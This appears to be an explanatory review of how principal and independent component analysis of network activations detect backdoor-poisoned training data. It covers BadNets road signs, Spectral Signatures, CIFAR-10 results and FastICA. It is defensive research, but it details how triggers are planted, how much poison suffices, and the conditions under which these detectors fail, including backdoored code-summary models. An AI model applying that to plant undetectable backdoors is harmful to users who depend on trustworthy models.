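# Principal and Independent Component Analysis for Separating Anomalous Neural Network Activations from Clean Ones

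## Activations, anomalies and what a linear transform can do

Principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA) are statistical methods that replace the coordinates of high-dimensional data with new ones, each a weighted sum of the originals. PCA chooses the weights so that the first few new coordinates capture as much of the data's variation as possible. ICA chooses them to make the new coordinates as independent of one another as possible, which in practice means making their distributions as far from Gaussian (bell-shaped) as possible. Since about 2018, security researchers have applied both methods to the internal states of neural networks, hoping to pick out the few inputs that a network handled abnormally from the many it handled normally.

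A model may handle an input abnormally for several reasons, such as an attack on the finished model or a lack of similar inputs in the training data. Much of the work on PCA and ICA concerns backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and that appear only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

### A stop sign with a sticker

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built an example that later papers keep returning to. They took a network that finds US road signs and classifies them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. They added stop signs to its training images, each with a picture roughly the size of a Post-it note pasted near the bottom, and labelled them as speed limits. The picture was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and depending on which they used, the trained network classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of the altered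 stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 87.1% to 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data, so a routine accuracy test would have given little or no warning. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck on it, the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

The stickered images are called poisoned samples. Their source class is "stop sign", and their target class is "speed limit", the label they carry in training. The speed-limit folder therefore contains many real speed-limit signs and a smaller number of stop signs with stickers. A defender could sort a few hundred images by eye, but would have to automate the sorting if there were millions or if the trigger were one that people do not notice.

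### One label, two routes

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers and passes them on, and the last layer produces a score for every label. The activation of an input at a given layer is the list of all the numbers that the layer produces for it, treated as a vector, or equivalently as a point in a space with many dimensions. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) uses activations of 4,096 numbers for each small photograph.

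*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho et al., 2018) gives the reason for looking at activations. A backdoored network labels a real speed-limit sign "speed limit" because it detects the features of a speed-limit sign. It gives a stop sign with a sticker the same label because it detects the features of a stop sign together with a sticker, and training has tied that combination to "speed limit". The activations, one or more steps before the label, may still differ between the two signs.

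Some direct evidence supports this picture. In the last convolutional layer of their road-sign network (convolutional layers scan the image for local patterns), Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was present. The sticker did not affect the other neurons. Chen and colleagues merged the handwritten digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The poisoned activations lay close to those of legitimate 4s, 5s and 6s. The 7s, 8s and 9s were much less separate from one another, presumably because training had not required the network to distinguish them.

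A sticker can be easier to detect in a late layer than in the image itself. In the pixels, it is a minor change compared with the variation in lighting, angle and background. But it predicts the training label very well, so training should amplify it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) make this argument in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. On small photographs, they found that the signal was too weak for their method in the raw images but strong enough at many of the later layers. Early layers mostly respond to edges and patches of colour, which reveal little about why an image got its label. On handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues detected more of the poison when they used only the last hidden layer (the one just before the label scores) than when they included earlier ones.

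All this describes what training tends to do. Tran and colleagues offer intuition and experiments, but they don't prove that every backdoor keeps its two routes visibly separate. A network could in principle merge the routes before the layer that the defender inspects.

### Two tasks and a common pipeline

Defenders face the problem in two situations, which *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) calls the training dataset level and the data level.

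In the first case, the defender wants to clean training data collected from sources that may be hostile, and usually has no trusted set of samples known to be clean. Chen and colleagues designed their method for this case, after noting that some earlier defences for handwritten digits had assumed 10,000 to 60,000 verified samples. It helps that the poisoned samples are all present, as a group under one label, but they also enter every average the defender computes, including those meant to describe normal data.

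In the other situation, the model is already in use, perhaps trained by somebody else, and the defender must accept or reject each input as it arrives. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) places this task at the inference stage, separate from cleaning data before training. The defender can use a trusted set to describe normal activations without contamination. But a triggered input may arrive alone, and a transform fitted to clean data will not have been adapted to it. Speed also matters. Guo and colleagues point out that a detector in a self-driving car has to respond in time.

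Most methods for either task follow the same four steps.

1. **Extract.** Run the samples through the network and record their activations at a chosen layer. When cleaning a training set, do this one label at a time.
2. **Transform.** Re-express the activations along new directions, usually keeping only a few.
3. **Score or cluster.** Give each sample an outlier score, a number that ranks it from ordinary to suspicious, or divide the samples into groups.
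4. **Decide.** Choose a threshold, or choose which group to distrust. Then remove the flagged samples and retrain, or reject the flagged input.

Activation clustering (Chen et al.) uses ICA in the second step and divides the activations into two clusters in the third. Spectral signatures (Tran et al.) uses PCA and then ranks the examples. Neither transform detects anomalies by itself. The third step does not show that a class contains anomalies either, because a clustering algorithm set to produce two clusters will split even a clean class, and a ranking always places some examples at the top. Deciding which examples, if any, are anomalous requires other information, such as an upper limit on how much of a class an attacker could have poisoned.

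### Directions, spread and tails

Activations of two numbers each are enough to show the few statistical ideas behind the transforms. Suppose four clean samples have the activations (8, 8), (2, 2), (6, 4) and (4, 6).

Their **mean** is the coordinate-by-coordinate average, (5, 5). Subtracting it leaves the deviations (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The **variance** of a coordinate is its average squared deviation, which is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5 for both coordinates. The **covariance** is the average product of the two deviations, (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4. It is positive because the coordinates tend to rise and fall together. The **covariance matrix** collects these numbers in a table with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5).

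**Projecting** an activation on a direction measures how far it lies from the mean along that direction. The calculation multiplies each coordinate of the deviation by the matching coordinate of a vector of length one in that direction and adds the products. For the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, the sample (8, 8) has projection (3 + 3)/√2, or about 4.24. The variance of the four samples' projections is 9 on this diagonal and 1 on the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2.

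Multiplying the covariance matrix by (1, 1), which lies along one of these diagonals, gives (9, 9), the same vector nine times as long. Multiplying it by (1, −1), which lies along the other, gives (1, −1) again. A vector that a matrix stretches without turning is an **eigenvector**, and the stretching factor is its eigenvalue. For a covariance matrix, the eigenvalue equals the variance along the eigenvector. The eigenvectors are the principal components, and the one with the largest eigenvalue comes first.

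**Whitening** removes the differences in spread. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis*, describes it as rotating the data so that the eigenvectors become the axes, then dividing each new coordinate by its standard deviation, the square root of its variance. In the example, this means dividing by 3 along the first diagonal and by 1 along the second. We can now measure a fifth, anomalous sample at (7, 3) against the four clean ones.

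| Activation | Projection on (1, 1)/√2 | Projection on (1, −1)/√2 | Distance from mean | Distance after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 8) | 4.24 | 0 | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| (2, 2) | −4.24 | 0 | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| (6, 4) | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (4, 6) | 0 | −1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (7, 3), anomalous | 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

The new sample does not stand out by ordinary distance, since two of the clean samples lie farther from the mean. After whitening, it is twice as far from the mean as any clean sample, because it lies in a direction in which clean samples hardly vary. Distance measured in units of the data's spread in each direction is called the Mahalanobis distance. The method worked here because the mean and covariance came from clean samples only.

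Variance measures how widely values spread, but a moderate spread shared by all the values can have the same variance as a tight cluster with a few extreme members. **Excess kurtosis** distinguishes the two. It is the average fourth power of the values after rescaling them to mean zero and variance one, minus 3, the average for a Gaussian. For example, nine zeros and a single 10 have mean 1 and standard deviation 3, so they rescale to nine values of −1/3 and one of 3. Their excess kurtosis is about 5.1, nearly all of it due to the outlier. Five zeros and five 10s rescale to five values of −1 and five of 1, which gives 1 − 3 = −2, the lowest possible value. Westfall (2014), in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, argues that kurtosis reflects outliers, or the tendency to produce them, and almost nothing about the peak, although textbooks used to present it as a measure of how pointed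 a distribution is.

ICA searches for this kind of structure, which remains after whitening has made all variances equal. Shlens explains that exactly Gaussian data have none left, because a whitened Gaussian cloud is the same in every direction.

Whatever its weights, a linear transform can only rotate, stretch and drop coordinates, so it helps when the anomalous activations are separated from the clean ones along some straight line through the space. If the anomalous activations formed a ring around the clean ones, their projection onto any single line would overlap the clean cluster. Dropping coordinates discards information, but it still helps because near and far points are hard to tell apart by distance in very high-dimensional spaces. Chen and colleagues reduced the dimension before clustering for this reason.

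### The mixture model

The speed-limit folder, with its majority of real speed limits and its minority of stickered stop signs, has a compact mathematical description, which Tran and colleagues use in their analysis:

F = (1 − ε)D + εW

D is the distribution of clean activations, W the distribution of anomalous ones, and F the distribution of the activations the defender has. Each sample from F comes from D with probability 1 − ε and from W with probability ε, so the plus sign means mixing two populations rather than adding two activations. In the example of nine zeros and a 10, D always gives 0, W always gives 10, and ε = 0.1. The mean of F is (1 − ε) times the mean of D plus ε times the mean of W, which here is 1, a value that no sample takes. The model requires ε to be below one half. Above that, the "anomalies" would be the majority, and the defender could not tell from the activations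 alone which group to distrust.

ε is the poison fraction, the share of a class's samples that are poisoned. Papers count it differently. Hayase and colleagues divide by the clean samples only, so that 250 poisoned images beside 5,000 clean ones make 5%, where the mixture formula gives 250/5,250, or 4.8%. The gap widens as the poison grows. Some papers quote the share of the entire training set instead. With ten classes of 5,000 images, the same attack then comes to about 0.5%.

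The amount of poisoned data an attack needs also varies. Hayase and colleagues found that 250 poisoned images were enough for a single-pixel trigger to work on 89% of the test photographs containing it. In their own, smaller version of the road-sign experiment, Chen and colleagues could not implant the backdoor when they poisoned 10% or less of the target class.

### Measuring success

A detector can miss anomalous samples or flag clean ones, so evaluating it requires two rates. The **true positive rate** is the share of anomalous samples that it flags, and the **false positive rate** is the share of clean samples that it flags. Because clean samples far outnumber anomalous ones, even a low false positive rate can mean that most of the samples it flags and discards are clean. For example, with 250 poisoned and 5,000 clean images, a detector with a true positive rate of 96% and a false positive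 rate of 5% flags 240 poisoned images and 250 clean ones.

Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. The area under this curve, the **AUROC**, equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two anomalous samples score 9 and 4 and three clean ones score 5, 2 and 1, the anomalous sample scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are, so the wasteful detector just described can still have a high AUROC.

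The **attack success rate** describes the model, not the detector. Guo and colleagues define it as the share of triggered test inputs from non-target classes that the model assigns to the target class. That definition does not fit when the attacker wants any wrong answer rather than a particular one. For that case, *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) uses one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean inputs. Its road-sign network had a clean accuracy of 85% and an attack success rate of 99.2%, which implies about 0.7% accuracy on signs with a sticker.

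A good true positive rate does not guarantee a low attack success rate after retraining. If a filter catches three quarters of 500 poisoned images, 125 remain. In experiments by Hayase and colleagues, 125 poisoned images were enough to plant a backdoor that worked 63% of the time.

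## PCA: finding a direction of unusually large variance

Stickered stop signs in the speed-limit folder can change the covariance matrix of the folder's activations even when none of their own activations looks unusual by itself. If this small group has a different mean from the rest of the folder, the difference adds variance along a single direction. If that direction has more variance than any other, it is the first principal component, and PCA will find it without any information about the trigger.

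### How a shifted minority adds variance

In the mixture F = (1 − ε)D + εW, let μ_D be the mean of the clean activations, μ_W the mean of the anomalous ones, and Δ = μ_D − μ_W. The overall mean lies on the line between μ_D and μ_W, closer to the mean of the larger group. It is ε‖Δ‖ from μ_D and (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from μ_W. If ε = 5% and ‖Δ‖ = 100, these distances are 5 and 95.

PCA measures variance around the overall mean, so each group contributes its internal scatter plus the square of its offset. A share 1 − ε of the samples has the squared offset ε²‖Δ‖², and a share ε has (1 − ε)²‖Δ‖². The weighted sum simplifies to ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². For all directions at once, this gives the formula that Tran and colleagues use in their proofs:

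Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

Σ_F, Σ_D and Σ_W are the covariance matrices of the mixture, the clean group and the anomalous group. ΔΔᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th coordinates of Δ. The term ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ and nothing in directions perpendicular to Δ. In the earlier example of nine zeros and a 10, neither group has any variance of its own, ε is 0.1 and ‖Δ‖ is 10. The formula therefore gives a variance of 0.09 × 100 = 9, which matches the standard deviation of 3. When the anomalous group is small, halving the number of anomalous samples roughly halves the added variance, while halving ‖Δ‖ quarters it.

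The idea of using variance to find outliers comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when part of the data is corrupt. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) point out in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that outliers in high dimensions can move the mean a long way even when they can't be identified individually. Suppose activations have 4,096 independent coordinates, each with variance 1. A typical clean activation then lies about √4096 = 64 from the mean. Shifting it by 10 in one direction increases the distance to about 64.8, a change no larger than the ordinary variation between clean samples. Along the direction of the shift, however, the activation has moved ten standard deviations.

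*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) gives an algorithm that uses unusually large variance to find corrupted points. When many corrupted points are displaced in the same direction, the covariance matrix has a large eigenvalue, and many of those points lie far from the mean along its eigenvector. In one version of the algorithm, the clean data have variance 1 in every direction, so an eigenvalue well above 1 must come from the corruption, but real activations have no such baseline.

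### The Spectral Signatures algorithm

Tran and colleagues applied the idea to backdoors in 2018. Their algorithm has six steps.

1. Train the network on the whole training set, poison included.
2. Take the samples of one label, record their activations at a late layer, and subtract the mean activation of that label.
3. Stack the centred activations as the rows of a matrix and compute its top right singular vector, v. This is the unit vector along which the rows have the largest sum of squared projections, so it is the first principal component under another name.
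4. Give each sample the square of its projection on v as its outlier score.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned samples the defender expects.
6. Once every label has gone through steps 2 to 5, retrain the network from a new random start.

The vectors v and −v are equally valid answers in step 3, so the sign of a projection doesn't show which side the poison is on. Squaring the projection removes the sign. The factor of 1.5 allows for clean samples that happen to score high. Retraining has to start from scratch because the first network already contains the backdoor.

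The algorithm does not identify the target class, so it removes samples from every class. With ten classes and a bound of 500 poisoned images, it discards 7,500 images, at least 7,000 of them clean. The defender must also supply the bound. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) object that a real defender is unlikely to know the poisoning rate, and they treat the share to remove as a setting to tune.

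### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the ranking works. They call D and W ε-spectrally separable if some threshold t meets two requirements along the first principal component of the mixture:

- less than a share ε of the clean activations lie farther than t from the overall mean;
- less than a share ε of the anomalous activations lie nearer than t.

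Their lemma assumes that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The groups are then ε-spectrally separable if ‖Δ‖², the squared distance between their means, is at least 6σ²/ε. This condition requires the means to be about 7.7σ apart when ε is 10%, 11σ when it is 5% and 24.5σ when it is 1%.

One of the proof's two parts uses Chebyshev's inequality. For a distribution of any shape with variance at most σ², at most a fraction σ²/s² of the values lie farther than s from the mean. This bound is ε when s = σ/√ε. So if the projections of the two groups' means on v are at least 2σ/√ε apart, a cut halfway between them leaves at most about a fraction ε of either group on the wrong side.

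The other part shows that v points closely enough along Δ for the projected gap to be that large. The mixture's variance along Δ is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², and its variance along v is at least as great, because v is the direction of largest variance. Scatter within the groups can account for at most σ² of the variance along v, and the shift has to supply the rest. With ⟨v, Δ⟩ for the projection of Δ on v, this means

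ε(1 − ε)⟨v, Δ⟩² ≥ ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² − σ²

Under the lemma's condition, σ² is at most a sixth of ε‖Δ‖². If ε is also below one half, ⟨v, Δ⟩² is at least two thirds of ‖Δ‖², which is at least 4σ²/ε. Taking square roots gives |⟨v, Δ⟩| ≥ 2σ/√ε, as required for the cut. The score measures distance from the overall mean instead of the clean mean, but this makes little difference when ε is small.

Even when the samples are separable in this sense, removing 1.5 times as many samples as were poisoned may not be enough. In a class of 5,000 samples with 250 poisoned, the definition allows up to 237 clean samples beyond the threshold. If all 237 scored higher than the poisoned ones, removing the top 375 samples would catch only 138 poisoned samples.

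The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. Chebyshev's inequality holds for every distribution with a given variance, and its bound is very loose for many of them. If both groups are Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, any shift between their means makes Δ the direction of largest variance. At ε = 5%, a distance of about 4σ then satisfies the definition, whereas the lemma requires 11σ.

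### The CIFAR-10 experiments of 2018

Tran and colleagues tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They chose eight pairs of classes, four by hand and four at random. For each pair, they added 250 or 500 poisoned images from one class to the other. The trigger was a single pixel, an X shape, or an L shape, in varying colours and positions. The network was a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, and they took the activations from its second-to-last block, where the method removed the most poison on average.

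The poison showed up in the singular values of the centred activations. Adding poisoned aeroplanes to the birds raised the top value from 1194 to 1613, but the second only from 1116 to 1207. Adding poisoned cars to the cats raised the top value from 1017 to 1884 and the second from 892 to 1031.

Removal worked well in most runs. Of the 18 attacks with 250 poisoned images, 13 had at most one poisoned image remaining, and the worst had 57. With 500 poisoned images, at most seven remained in any attack. The retrained networks classified between 92.2% and 93.0% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 92.67% for a network trained on clean data. They assigned triggered images to the target class at most 1.5 percentage points more often than a clean network did.

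The clean-up tended to remove fewer images when the trigger was less reliable. In all five attacks where it missed more than one of the 250 images, the trigger had worked on fewer than 90% of test images beforehand. In 12 of the other 13 attacks, the trigger had worked on more than 95%. This fits the argument that training amplifies a useful trigger. The more the network relied on the trigger, the farther apart the two groups of activations seem to have been.

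The groups did not have to be as far apart as the lemma requires. Adding the aeroplanes moved the mean activation of the bird class by 6.19. If there were 500 aeroplanes, they made up one eleventh of the class, so the gap between their mean and the clean birds' mean was 11 times that shift, about 68. The clean birds' largest variance was about 1194²/5000, or 285, so the lemma requires a gap of at least 137. For the cats, the gap was about 81 and the lemma requires at least 117. Yet in every attack on these classes with 500 poisoned images, at most seven of those images survived.

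The algorithm failed on raw pixels even after Tran and colleagues turned off the random flips and shifts that move the trigger during training. A one-pixel trigger changes only three of an image's 3,072 numbers, so Δ is short and adds very little variance.

They also made the clean data more varied by merging cats and dogs into one class, "pets". This is a demanding test because the two halves are equal (ε = ½), so the difference between cats and dogs has a weight of ¼ in the covariance, while the difference due to a 5% minority has a weight of less than 0.05. Even so, no poisoned cars remained among the pets in any of eight runs. When they reversed the attack and labelled poisoned pets as cars, at most six remained.

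Poisoning more of the training data can make an attack harder to detect. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) reran the 2018 method on CIFAR-10 with a small bright square as the trigger. The AUROC fell from 0.934 when 1% of the whole training set was poisoned to 0.811 at 5% and 0.545 at 10%, although the trigger worked on 97.2% of test images at 10%. Tamang does not explain the drop, but the position of the mean would account for it. All the poisoned samples go into one class, where they make up about 9%, 33% and 50% of the samples. At 50%, the class mean lies halfway between the clean and poisoned groups, so their activations are equally far from it and have squared projections of about the same size.

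### When the largest variance belongs to the clean data

Spectral Signatures depends on the poison producing the largest variance in the class. This assumption fails in a small invented data set. The clean samples are Gaussian with mean (0, 0), uncorrelated coordinates, and variance 4 horizontally and 1 vertically. The anomalous samples make up 5% of the total and have the same covariance, but their mean is (0, 6).

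| | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis |
|---|---|---|
| Variance within each group | 4 | 1 |
| Added by the shift (0.05 × 0.95 × 6²) | 0 | 1.71 |
| Variance of the mixture | 4 | 2.71 |

The horizontal axis still has the larger variance, so PCA ranks it first. Both groups have the same distribution along it, so the squared projection gives an AUROC of 0.5, no better than random scoring. Among 1,000 samples with 50 anomalies, removing the 75 highest-scoring samples would catch about four anomalies by chance. On the vertical axis, which PCA discards when it keeps only one direction, the same score would have an AUROC above 0.999.

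Small changes to the data reverse the ranking. The vertical axis comes first if the shift exceeds about 7.9 with 5% anomalous samples, or if the anomalous share exceeds about 9.2% with a shift of 6. At 5%, the lemma would require a shift of 21.9, because σ² must be at least 4, the larger variance.

*Maximum Margin Principal Components* (Luo and Durrant, 2017) analyzes the general case, with PCA used to prepare data for classification. It considers two Gaussian classes that share a covariance matrix and whose means differ along one eigenvector of that matrix. If PCA keeps a single direction, it keeps the one that separates the classes only when the variance along it, including the contribution of the shift between the means, is larger than the variance along every other eigenvector. The result is either the best possible direction for classification or the worst. The paper adds that unequal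 class sizes make failure more likely, because the shift's contribution is weighted by ε(1 − ε), which falls from 0.25 for equal classes to 0.0475 when the smaller class is 5% of the data and 0.0099 when it is 1%.

The same effect can be a nuisance for statisticians who want the principal components of the clean data. In *Mean-Shift PCA by Knockoff Mean*, Li, Li and Yao (2026) give a two-dimensional example in which shifting 15% of the samples turns the first component almost perpendicular to that of the clean data. They also note that when there are about as many dimensions as samples, a shift produces a separate large eigenvalue only if it exceeds a threshold.

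Hayase and colleagues found that poisoned activations in real networks often differ from clean ones along directions of low variance. In one attack with 250 poisoned images, the two groups were indistinguishable when projected onto the top two principal components. They were separated by a different pair of directions, along which the activations varied less.

Their tests of Spectral Signatures on CIFAR-10 also show the abrupt change that Luo and Durrant's analysis predicts. With 500 images carrying a single-pixel trigger, cleaning and retraining reduced the attack success rate from 94.2% to 0.4%. With 250, the rate only fell from 89.0% to 88.0%. With 125, it rose from 62.7% to 83.4%, because the filter removed clean images and left the poisoned ones. In another attack, whose poisoned images look correctly labelled to a person, the method found all the poisoned images when there were 250,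 but only one when there were 125. The method also failed against 500 images with a faint periodic pattern as the trigger, leaving a success rate of 97.6%, so the amount of poison is not the only factor.

These results are worse than those of Tran and colleagues, who removed most of the poison in every attack with 250 images. Both groups used similar ResNets, but Hayase and colleagues mostly tested one pair of classes, trucks labelled as deer. The comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from the classes, the triggers or the layer.

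One remedy is to score samples on more than one direction. Le and colleagues tested this on models that summarise computer code, using from 1 to 50 singular vectors. The trigger made the models describe a function with a fixed false sentence. When 1% of the training data was poisoned, the average attack success rate after cleaning and retraining was 97.8% with one to three vectors and 10.8% with ten or more. This may be because, according to the formula, a given shift adds only about a fifth as much variance at 1% poisoning as at 5%, so its direction is more likely to rank below the first few.

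Extra vectors did not help at higher poisoning rates. With 5% poison, the average attack success rate was 75.9% with one to three vectors and 82.2% with ten or more, a difference well within the margins of error. The usual setting for code models is ten vectors and a removal share of 1.5 times the poisoning rate, but other settings worked better in six of the nine attack scenarios. Le and colleagues identified the better settings by retraining the model and measuring how often the trigger still worked. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot make that measurement.

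Hayase and colleagues instead rescale the data with a robust estimate of the clean covariance, so that ordinary variation no longer dominates. Their method has since replaced the 2018 algorithm as the spectral baseline in some comparisons, including the one in *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Yang and colleagues still describe ordinary variation within a class as a persistent obstacle. They reconstruct each activation as a weighted average of activations from trusted samples of the same class (30 per class by default), subtract the result, and look for a shift that many of the remainders share. On each of three image data sets, their average true positive rate across twelve attacks was above 99.5%, and their average false positive rate was below 2%.

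## ICA: finding directions that are not Gaussian

PCA put the wrong axis of the invented data set first because it ranks directions by variance. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so PCA can no longer rank them. ICA starts from the whitened data and compares directions by the shape of the distribution along each one.

### Unmixing independent sources

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, explain the method with two people talking in a room that contains two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on its distance from the speakers. The problem is to recover the voices from the recordings without knowing the weights. For any number of voices and as many microphones, the model is

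x = As

Here x is the vector of recorded values, s is the vector of sources (the voices), and A is the mixing matrix, which holds the weights. Both s and A are unknown. The model assumes that the sources are independent, meaning the value of one gives no information about the values of the others. Once ICA has estimated A, its inverse gives the sources, s = A⁻¹x.

The ICA model is usually an approximation for activations, since they need not be mixtures of independent sources. *Large-Sample Properties of Blind Estimation of the Linear Discriminant Using Projection Pursuit* (Radojičić, Nordhausen and Virta, 2021) proves that the model holds exactly in one relevant case, where the data come from two Gaussian groups with different means and the same covariance matrix. In suitable coordinates, one source contains the difference between the groups plus noise, and the other sources contain only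 noise.

ICA cannot determine the scale, sign or order of the sources. Doubling a source and halving its column in A leaves x unchanged, so the scale is arbitrary, and the usual convention gives every source variance one. Reversing the sign of both the source and its column also leaves x unchanged, so the sign is arbitrary, as it is for a principal component. The order is arbitrary because the sources can be rearranged as long as the columns of A are rearranged to match. ICA therefore has no equivalent of PCA's first principal component, and to rank the components the defender needs a separate measure, such as how non-Gaussian each one is.

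### Why the sources must not be Gaussian

Whitening makes coordinates uncorrelated, but not necessarily independent. For example, whitening moves the four clean samples used earlier to (1.41, 0), (−1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (0, −1.41). The two coordinates have zero covariance, but they are dependent because whenever one is nonzero, the other is zero. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the samples' coordinates to (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The coordinates are now independent, since the second is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever the value of the first.

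The rotation doesn't change the covariance matrix, so we need another statistic, such as excess kurtosis, to identify the independent axes. Excess kurtosis is −1 along each of the old axes and −2 along each of the new, independent ones, which is farther from the Gaussian value of zero.

This happens because sums of independent variables tend to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves, which is the content of the central limit theorem. For excess kurtosis there is an exact rule. If s₁ and s₂ are independent sources with variance one and excess kurtoses κ₁ and κ₂, and if w₁² + w₂² = 1, then

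excess kurtosis of (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂) = w₁⁴κ₁ + w₂⁴κ₂

An equal blend of two sources that each have an excess kurtosis of 6 has w₁⁴ = w₂⁴ = ¼, so its excess kurtosis is only 3. A search for the most non-Gaussian projection therefore ends at a single source.

The same reasoning shows why ICA fails when more than one source is Gaussian. A linear combination of Gaussian sources is also Gaussian, so after whitening, any pair of perpendicular axes gives independent coordinates, and ICA cannot identify the pair that matches the original sources. A single Gaussian source is not a problem, because only one direction remains for it once ICA has found the others.

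### FastICA

Hyvärinen calls FastICA "probably the most widely used algorithm" for ICA in the University of Helsinki's *Publications by topic*. It usually runs as follows.

1. **Centre** the data by subtracting the mean.
2. **Whiten** them with PCA, and call the result z. Only a rotation now separates z from the sources.
3. **Search** for a direction w, a vector of length one, along which the projection w·z is as non-Gaussian as possible. The measure of non-Gaussianity is the contrast.
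4. **Repeat** for further directions, keeping each one perpendicular to the rest.

The second step uses PCA to rescale directions and doesn't have to discard any. *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, 1997) recommends reducing the dimension with PCA when the covariance matrix is singular, meaning that the data have no variance in some direction. Dropping directions with small but nonzero variance is riskier, because it could remove the vertical axis of the invented data set before the search begins.

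With kurtosis as the contrast, the search repeats a short calculation:

w ← E[z(w·z)³] − 3w, then divide w by its length

E stands for the average over the samples. The formula uses the gradient of kurtosis, which points along w wherever kurtosis reaches a maximum or minimum among vectors of length one, so another round of the calculation there returns the same line. If we write w in the coordinates of the true sources, each round replaces every wᵢ by κᵢwᵢ³ before rescaling. Cubing quickly makes large coordinates dominate. With two sources of equal excess kurtosis and a start at (0.8, 0.6), the next three directions are (0.92, 0.39), (0.997, 0.075) and (1.000, 0.0004). A start at (0.6, 0.8) leads to the other source. When there are many directions, the search can also stop at a poor local optimum, and Radojičić and colleagues warn that good starting values are crucial.

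Fourth powers grow so fast that a few extreme samples can dominate the average. Hyvärinen's alternative contrast replaces the fourth power with the function log-cosh, the natural logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine, which grows roughly in proportion to distance once values are large. The contrast is the average of log-cosh over the projected data minus its average for a Gaussian of the same variance, and the search looks for a large positive or negative difference. The update changes to

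w ← E[z tanh(w·z)] − E[1 − tanh²(w·z)]w

because the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is the derivative of log-cosh. To test the idea, Hyvärinen mixed four artificial signals and added four outliers of size ±10. The kurtosis version recovered the signals clearly less well than the log-cosh version, and ten rounds were always enough for either to settle.

A second search could easily find the same direction as the first. The one-by-one version of FastICA prevents this by removing w's projections onto all earlier directions after every update. The symmetric version updates all directions together and then makes them perpendicular without favouring any of them. *Projection Pursuit for non-Gaussian Independent Components* (Virta, Nordhausen and Oja, 2016) compared the two approaches for a related contrast. Symmetric estimation was generally better at separating individual sources from each other. In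 large samples, both were equally good at separating the sources as a group from Gaussian noise, and a defender may need only that.

### The kurtosis of a shifted minority

To see how non-Gaussian an anomalous group makes the data, suppose that, along some direction, the clean projections are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the anomalous ones are Gaussian with mean δ and variance 1. Each projection is then the sum of Gaussian noise and an independent offset that equals δ with probability ε and 0 otherwise. Let q = ε(1 − ε).

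- The offset has variance qδ² and the noise has variance 1, so the total variance is 1 + qδ².
- The average fourth power of the offset around its mean is q(1 − 3q)δ⁴. Subtracting three times its squared variance, 3q²δ⁴, leaves q(1 − 6q)δ⁴. This difference is the fourth cumulant.
- Fourth cumulants of independent variables add up, and a Gaussian has a fourth cumulant of zero. The sum of offset and noise therefore has the fourth cumulant q(1 − 6q)δ⁴ too.
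- Excess kurtosis is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance.

Putting ε back in gives

excess kurtosis = ε(1 − ε)(1 − 6ε(1 − ε))δ⁴ / (1 + ε(1 − ε)δ²)²

In the invented data set, ε is 0.05 and the anomalous group lies 6 standard deviations from the clean one on the vertical axis. The numerator is 0.0475 × 0.715 × 1,296, or about 44.0, and the denominator is 2.71², or about 7.34, so the excess kurtosis on the vertical axis is about 6.0. On the horizontal axis, where the groups coincide, δ is 0 and so is the excess kurtosis. With enough samples to make the averages accurate, a single FastICA update turns any starting direction (w₁, w₂) with w₂ ≠ 0 into (0, 6.0w₂³), which lies along the vertical axis, the direction that PCA ranked last.

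Radojičić and colleagues, following Peña and Prieto (2001), explain that for two such Gaussian groups ICA in general finds the direction Σ⁻¹Δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix within each group and Δ is the difference between the means. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard classification method, computes the same direction from labelled samples. ICA can estimate it without labels, though less precisely.

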